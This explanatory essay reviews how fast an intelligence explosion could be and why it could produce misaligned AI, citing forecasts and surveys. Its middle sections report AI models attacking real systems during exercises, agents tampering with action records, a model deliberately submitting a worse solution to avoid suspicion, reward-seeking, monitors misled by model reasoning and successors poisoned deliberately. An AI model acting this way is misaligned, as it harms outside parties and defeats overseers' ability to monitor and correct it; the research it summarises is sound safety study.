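Both steps are shaky. If a human-level model needed only 10^26 operations, the gap to the brain would be two orders of magnitude instead of five. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are mostly guesswork, and the three describe their work as a rough research note. They estimate that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology and about six near the physical limits, but those gains would require new factories.

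Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a wider range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Chips and software together had recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year, so even six orders of magnitude represent about six years of progress. GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, came out six years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The Forethought study simulates what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. At first, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster. It then speeds up or slows down depending on the returns to research, which fall as the software nears its limit. The study gives these approximate probabilities:

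| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

Making thirty years' worth of AI progress in a single year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a fundamentally new kind of AI. The results change little if the company has to train each new model from scratch.

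These probabilities apply only if AI research becomes fully automated and nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. They also assume that a shortage of compute for experiments is only a moderate obstacle. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, but a few years of progress in one year, the middle of its range, seems a reasonable estimate, with ten years possible but less likely.

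Uncertainty about r alone makes the timing very hard to predict. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one of the published ranges for r, about 0.7 to 2.1. Among the cases where r is above 1, half reach the model's infinity within about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years.

More effective compute may not improve every ability equally. Ord warns that even a system with unlimited effective compute might do poorly in fields where a computer cannot check the answers.

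### From better AI to greater power

A system can become much more capable without gaining any power outside its data centre. To change the world, it needs new technology or control over existing technology.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce, in less than a decade, technological progress that would take a century at the pace of the last hundred years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the systems were becoming cheaper to run and companies were buying more chips.

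They put these figures into a growth model for the whole economy, in which new ideas become much harder to find. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, which includes no software explosion, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which would be enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress. Technology could therefore advance very quickly even if r is below 1.

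The calculation treats research as pure thinking, but scientists also have to run experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that experiments limit the speed of discovery however intelligent the experimenter is.

Luuk simulates an agent that searches for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. With probability s, which represents its intelligence, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share q of the hypotheses would lead to progress, its chance of picking one of those is s + (1 − s)q. If half the hypotheses are useful, an agent with an s of 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one with an s of 0.1. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. It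 can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

Intelligence therefore helps most when nearly all ideas are dead ends, but it does not shorten any single test. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100.

That last result mostly follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, which MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute. They expect AI to put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the most informative experiments, and to replace some experiments with simulations or old data. They also argue that a century's worth of progress could come mainly from fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science. This last argument preserves the headline figure but matters less for survival, because a decade with a century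 of progress in mathematics and little in biology would be far less dangerous than one with a century of progress in both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote, crediting Trammell, that the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear if extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort might then make progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas got no harder to find. Ideas do get harder to find, so the speed-up would be smaller than that.

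The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing different lengths of time. Luuk argues against takeoffs that last from minutes to weeks, and expects major experimental breakthroughs to take months or years, which leaves time for many of them in a decade. The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could invent and build an unknown weapon over a weekend, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the world could change beyond recognition in ten years. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because specialised materials need supply chains and new products must comply with regulations.

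A misaligned system might not need new technology. Luuk accepts that in purely digital settings an agent can test ideas at computer speed, and that it could move money or take over cloud servers before anyone responded. The need for experiments therefore gives people more time to prepare for new weapons than for attacks on existing computer networks. His policy conclusions, which concern what AI systems can reach and know, follow partly from this digital exception.

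### How much time there is to respond

With a three-month floor, a company would have four chances a year to examine a new generation of AI before using it to build the next. The floor does not limit how much changes between examinations. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about 1.8-fold in each three-month round. If three years of progress happened in one year, it would grow nearly sixfold, and if ten years did, about 300-fold.

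A fault that was harmless in one generation might be impossible to contain in the next. Ord warns that such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. Four examinations a year might also miss a lot, because developers can keep changing a model after its initial training.

Safety tests also take time, and six weeks of them would fit into a three-month round but not a one-week round. A company on one-week rounds would have to either wait for the results or let a system it had not finished testing build its successor. If a government required the company to wait, the generation time could not be shorter than the tests.

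People might also recognise an explosion too late. Suppose an AI system improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity, and that nobody can determine from measurements over a limited period what will happen later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what rate of acceleration to look for. If each improvement doubles software quality, this observer needs roughly eight or nine of them to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. In Chan and colleagues' example, the model reaches infinity less than two months after the ninth doubling. An explosion made up of many small improvements would be easier to detect early, but real observers would see far less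 than this ideal one.

Once people recognise a warning, they still have to agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but the people in charge would still need time to understand it and persuade each other. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

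## Why a fast explosion could produce misaligned systems

The worry about a fast explosion is that ordinary training already produces some misalignment, and that people would be less able to notice and repair it. Speed alone does not give an AI system bad goals, and a company could go through ten generations in a year and still end up with a system that does what people intended. Several mechanisms could make a fast explosion produce misaligned systems, but each needs conditions that may not hold.

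### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Much of the training that makes AI systems good at research is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model can score well by doing what its developers meant, or by working out what the grader will accept. If the grader is accurate, both approaches lead to the same behaviour, so training cannot favour either.

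In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second approach reward-seeking and separate it from the first by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

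The models came from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused only on capabilities and included no safety training. The early model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. It broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

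A second test used harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training had not just made them more obedient to everyone. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

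*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on another model does not overturn the o3 result, but it makes it important to know when training spreads the trait.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework, checked on actual training runs, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced only there, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all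 hundred. In *Physics of RL*, a simpler toy model of the same process, even a habit that is very rare at first can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

But doing what the developers meant is also a general strategy, so varied training alone can't explain why models would learn to seek reward instead. The explanation also requires graders that make mistakes, because a reward-seeker then scores higher than a model that does the job properly. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have less time to find faulty graders, and Anthropic reports that finding them is already getting harder as models improve.

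### The incidents of 2026

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic had first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning the models from various points in the incidents and changing the evidence they saw.

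The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. As signs that its surroundings were real grew stronger, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm in pursuit of its task.

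The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

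In all four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as severe. The models did what the exercise asked with far too little regard for anyone else, but these findings are evidence against the idea that they were secretly pursuing goals of their own.

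Other cases are less reassuring. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did coordinate, and they tried to tamper with records of their actions. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

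UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found similar recklessness in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were at first unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

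Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated exercise that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

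The incidents only partly support the grader mechanism. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that learned cheating is also the main reason some models try to leave their test environments more often than others. However, it found no single cause for Mythos 5's self-serving reasoning, and milder forms did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

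### Human oversight becomes thinner

If people could check everything that automated researchers did, they could catch misaligned behaviour whatever its cause. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calculates how little of an automated laboratory's output people could read. Ten thousand automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one part in ten thousand of that output. If the number of automated researchers grew as fast as the world's computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, the same thousand people could read only about one part in a million after four years.

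These ratios are less worrying than they sound, because the director of a large human laboratory doesn't read all of her staff's notes either. She relies on summaries by people she trusts. In an automated laboratory, AI systems would have to write those summaries and report problems. Limited human oversight is therefore dangerous if the automated overseers are unreliable, especially if they make the same mistakes as the systems they monitor.

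After the Mythos 5 incident, for example, Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of what had happened. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were not real. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

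Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead overseers because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. Lermen cites tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model mentioned being in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while measurements of its internal activity detected signs of this awareness in 29%. To gain efficiency, AI researchers might replace written reasoning with numerical forms that people cannot read.

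Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Its standard filters against cyberattacks would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, but the company had switched them off for the exercises, as is usual in such tests. However, Anthropic evaluated the monitors after it knew what had gone wrong. In a fast explosion, a company would often need the right monitor in place before the first failure of its kind.

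People also tend to stop checking a process that has gone well for a while. A few rounds of good results from an automated laboratory could make its staff less attentive just as its systems became more powerful. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise needed to recognise or fix a problem.

### How misalignment could pass to the next generation

If AI systems design their successors, a flaw in one generation could affect all later ones, and small risks could add up quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first system is aligned and each generation keeps its predecessor's alignment with probability 0.98. The chance that ten successive generations all do so is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. If the probability is 0.90, the chance falls to about 0.35.

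This assumes that nobody ever repairs a misaligned generation. Let p be the probability that an aligned system produces an aligned successor, and c the probability that people correct the fault when the current system is misaligned. If aₙ is the probability that generation n is aligned, then

aₙ₊₁ = p × aₙ + c × (1 − aₙ)

The calculation also assumes that each generation is a fresh gamble. At the other extreme, all the risk comes from one shared cause, such as a training method that either works every time or fails at once. The probability that the tenth generation is aligned then depends only on whether the method works:

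| Invented assumption | p = 0.98 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Independent errors, 10% chance of correction each time | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Independent errors, 50% chance of correction each time | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| One shared cause, no correction | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Correction makes a very large difference, but the table counts a sequence as successful even if several generations were misaligned along the way. That is reasonable only if none of those generations did irreparable harm or prevented the correction. Both conditions are easier to meet with the systems of 2026 than with a superintelligence. A faster explosion makes correction less likely because people have less time to find the fault before the next generation takes over.

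Correlated errors have two opposite effects. A method that works for the first few generations is more likely to work for the rest, so an unbroken run of successes is more probable than the simple multiplication suggests. But if the AI systems that check a new model share its flaw, they will probably miss it, and the chance of correcting it could be close to zero.

Nobody has measured p for frontier systems. In the nearest experiment, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small language models traits such as superstitious optimism, misanthropy and misalignment, then repeatedly trained new models on text their predecessors had produced. The traits mostly faded or stayed at the same strength. They grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, and when they did, the text usually became less coherent. In one experiment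 with chat answers, adding two examples to the original 24 made the trait fade instead of grow.

Traits grew more reliably when the same model kept training to prefer its latest answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. This makes a steady build-up of misalignment less likely, provided developers limit this kind of continuous training.

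A flaw can become more dangerous without growing, however. With enough data, some traits lasted at least 20 rounds without weakening, and a constant tendency to deceive would matter much more in a system that could run a laboratory than in one that can barely write code. Removing the obviously bad outputs from the training data may not keep a flaw out of the next model. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes unwanted traits passing from one model to another through subtler patterns in the data.

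These traits pass on by accident, but Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could also deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. To do so, it would need access to their training, a goal that extends beyond its current task, and a way past the checks. Automating AI research would give it that access, but there is much less evidence that systems have such goals. Anthropic found none in its four cases, and Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that four Claude models never sabotaged safety research unprompted. Those models had far less to gain from sabotage, and far less chance of succeeding, than a system in charge of a laboratory would have.

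### Large jumps in capability

People learn to make a technology safe largely from its failures. With AI, this works if the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) identifies the difficult cases as "dangerous inputs", meaning situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely use trial and error to learn how a system behaves in these situations, so they have to infer it from the system's behavior in situations where going rogue would fail.

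The inference becomes weaker as the two kinds of situation become more different. In a fast explosion, a company might test a system that has no chance of escaping and three months later be running one that could escape. Lermen warns that the company might then be unable to go back to an earlier model, retrain the new one or pause, because the new system could prevent all three.

Even ordinary progress has produced surprises. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the misalignment of Mythos 5 was. Its tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

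The same investigation provides evidence against a simple link between capability and misalignment. Anthropic scored self-serving reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the most aligned. The older production models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Scores generally fell, although Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely. Jumps in capability are therefore dangerous mainly because their effects on behaviour are hard to predict. A bigger jump could well produce a better-behaved system, but people would have less reason to be confident of that.

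### Capability research is easier to score

An explosion would be much safer if alignment research sped up as much as capabilities research. Lermen expects capabilities research to gain more, because automated researchers do best when a computer can score their results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. There is no equally clear score for whether a system is honest or would let people correct it. A model that recognises a test can fake good behaviour, but not the ability to solve a programming problem.

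Some open questions in alignment are also conceptual, and more experiments do not settle them. For example, researchers have to decide what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

Alignment research could finish too late if automation speeds it up less than capability research, even if both become much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without automation the necessary alignment research would take eight years and superintelligence ten, so alignment would be ready two years early. If automation makes alignment research five times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives after 12 months, but the alignment research takes about 19 months and finishes seven months late.

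The difference may not be this large. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could also accelerate safety research, and that AI systems have already found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts had. Parts of alignment research can also be scored. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, hid unwanted behaviours in AI models and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate them. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it hardly ever raised false alarms.

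When the researchers first tried simpler rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing to find. However, they knew which behaviours they had hidden, and nobody has a list of a new system's actual flaws. The experiment makes it likely that automation will help find known kinds of misalignment, but it is weaker evidence about unknown kinds.

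Good behaviour can spread beyond the setting in which it was trained, just as cheating can. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as honesty, and their behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. The improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. These results suggest that Lermen is right about the direction of the difference but may overestimate its size, at least for the alignment problems that researchers already know how to describe.

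### MIRI's argument that failure is the default

MIRI expects anything like current methods to produce misaligned systems by default, and argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI cites the board game Go to support its premise that AI will not stop at human level. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can add computing power to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge a human brain.

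The most disputed premise is that a superintelligence's goals will very probably be wrong. Developers can observe what a system does in training, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A system would behave well whether it wanted what its developers want, wanted high scores, or wanted something else entirely and benefited from seeming helpful. Most of these goals would give a superintelligence no reason to look after people once it could do without them. Unless training somehow selects one of the few safe goals, a bad outcome requires no particular accident. The o3 experiment supports part of this reasoning, since the late model mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader valued honesty and mostly broke it otherwise.

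One reply is that training has worked better than this argument predicts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person, though he thinks it would be close. This would be very unlikely if models' goals were close to a random draw from all those compatible with good behaviour in training. Training on human writing may make human-like values much easier for a model to learn than strange ones. Hubinger is still very worried about future systems.

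Carlsmith replies that developers do not have to give a system perfect values. They can first make sure that it follows instructions on inputs where it could do no great harm, then work out how to make this behaviour carry over to dangerous ones. This is less demanding than giving it a full set of human values, and OpenAI's results suggest that behaviour can carry over to new situations. But none of those tests gave a model a real chance to escape human control.

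MIRI can accept all of this evidence about current models, because its claim concerns systems that no longer depend on human approval. Weaker systems would probably behave well with safe goals, but also with many unsafe ones. The word "default" is therefore stronger than the evidence yet supports, since it assumes that the good behaviour seen so far will not last, while MIRI's critics have to assume that it will. In a gradual takeoff, people could test these assumptions by giving AI systems a little more power at a time and watching how they use it. In a fast one, the first proper test might come only when people could no longer switch the system off.

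## How probable an unfriendly explosion is

The probability of an unfriendly intelligence explosion is the product of two others:

P(unfriendly explosion) = P(explosion) × P(misaligned and not corrected | explosion)

The vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the share of explosions in which the resulting systems are misaligned and people fail to correct them. Someone who gives an explosion a 40% chance and thinks a quarter of explosions would go wrong in this way gets a product of 10%. So does someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance but is certain that it would go wrong. The first person has good reason to work on alignment, while the second would see little point in anything except prevention.

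The first factor also needs a deadline, since an explosion by 2030 is less likely than one by 2100.

### What the published figures measure

Most published figures are for something else, such as human extinction, a takeover by AI systems, or the arrival of human-level AI. Converting a takeover figure requires two more numbers. Let T be the probability of a takeover, h the probability that an unfriendly explosion leads to one, and g the probability of a takeover without an unfriendly explosion, perhaps because people gradually hand power to misaligned systems. Then

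T = h × P(unfriendly explosion) + g

Suppose a forecaster puts T at 10%. If h is 80% and g is 2%, the probability of an unfriendly explosion is about 10%. If g is 6% instead, that probability falls to about 5%. If g is 2% but h is only 40%, it rises to about 20%. Few forecasters publish their h and g, so a takeover forecast of 10% is consistent with any of these probabilities. Inferring the probability from an extinction forecast requires a further assumption, because a takeover might leave many people alive.

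In the largest survey of AI researchers, the answers varied with the wording of the question. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered questions for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts assigned wordings at random, so researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

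Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave the same chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same. An intelligence explosion could begin once AI can do AI research, perhaps long before it can do physical work such as roof repair, so neither date is a forecast of when an explosion would start.

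### Surveys that asked about an explosion

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion directly, giving each researcher one of three questions. The first presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. Taking the midpoint of each answer band gives an average probability of about 44%.

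The other two questions assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most researchers therefore seemed to expect a dramatic speedup eventually but doubted that it would be sudden.

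These answers may understate the chance of an explosion as defined in 2026, because AI progress could become ten times faster without the rest of technology doing so. They are also old, since the researchers gave them before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task had moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

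A smaller study asked more directly about AI progress. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

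Those two years would have to begin by January 2027, so the figures are for a very early acceleration. When the forecasters assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, their medians were closer together, at 20.5% and 18%. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be too late for METR's deadline but not for an explosion in the 2030s.

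The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year. The specialists' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap remained. With so few participants, the exact medians mean little, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Even if the groups agreed on the first factor of the product, they would apparently still disagree about the danger.

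The answers also depend on who is asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

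Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. One academic said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which also have investors to impress. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so their counts cannot be taken to represent the whole profession. But if opinion varies this much by employer, the average in any survey depends partly on how many company researchers answer it.

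### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that those who expect an explosion bear the burden of proof and have not met it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) addresses the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In his view, this claim depends on assumptions about growth that its leading defenders have not adequately supported.

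Some of the evidence for his view comes from the history of research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, so society has to double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh shows that diminishing returns can limit a system's intelligence even if it keeps improving itself forever. If its intelligence starts at 100 and its successive gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, it never exceeds 200.

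The 13 years would shorten if research sped up, however. A workforce that made 13 years' worth of discoveries in one year would also halve its productivity in that year. An automated workforce could make up for that only by growing fast enough, which depends on r, the returns to research effort.

Thorstad's most specific argument is against Nick Bostrom's model of an explosion. Bostrom describes the growth of a system's intelligence I as

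dI/dt = effort / recalcitrance

where recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the system more intelligent. Bostrom supposes that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months, in line with improvements in chips and software. If human effort stayed roughly constant over that time, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I. Once the AI supplies the effort itself, effort grows in proportion to I, so dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

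Thorstad denies that intelligence has been doubling at anything like that rate. An online *Summary* of his paper explains that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate of change in Bostrom's equation becomes I/I, which is constant, so intelligence grows linearly even though the AI is doing all the work of improving itself.

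This is a strong objection to Bostrom's numbers, but it depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points each time its computing power doubles. If its computing power grows exponentially, its rating grows only linearly, which looks like diminishing returns. But every 400 points multiplies its expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so by that measure its ability grows exponentially too. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much research a system can do. Estimates of r measure this more directly, but they fall on both sides of 1, so Thorstad's demand for better evidence is still reasonable, even though there is more evidence now than when he wrote.

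Another reply uses a model of the whole economy by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, described in an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In the model, growth can become explosive despite strong diminishing returns. Even if doubling the inputs that the economy can accumulate, such as machines and AI workers, raised output by only 60%, growing knowledge could make up the difference. The essay objects that the gains from knowledge would have to fully offset the diminishing returns, which is a very large assumption. The dispute therefore depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

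The explosion Thorstad argues against is also much more extreme than one as defined in 2026, which need not produce anything orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. His argument is a good reason to consider a runaway explosion less likely, but it applies less to a short one, which could still leave people unable to correct misaligned systems.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the burden of proof by asking how humanity would survive. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough:

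- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems do not destroy humanity because their goals prevent it.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The probability of this is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each is 90%, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

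Cappelen and colleagues consider five imaginary forecasters. The first four columns below give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The fifth, calculated from these figures, gives the chance that alignment and oversight both fail once extremely powerful AI exists.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Last two both fail | Humanity destroyed |
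|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 72% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 66% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on how likely each layer is to fail, so across all four layers their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because each layer faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to last even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be more than 75% confident in alignment and oversight together to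 put the risk below 5%.

The 5% from Cappelen and colleagues covers a few thousand years, not just the coming decades. Small risks accumulate over that time, so an annual risk of one in a thousand would add up to about 95% over 3,000 years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction, and extremely powerful AI could arrive gradually, without an explosion.

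The estimate also depends on how many layers one lists. A fifth layer that worked half the time would cut the moderate optimist's 6% to 3%. But the estimate will be too low if it ignores that the layers can fail for a common reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we are equally likely to live in a hard world, where each layer independently fails 90% of the time, or an easy one, where each fails 10% of the time. Each layer considered alone then fails half the time, but all four fail together about 33% of the time instead of 6%.

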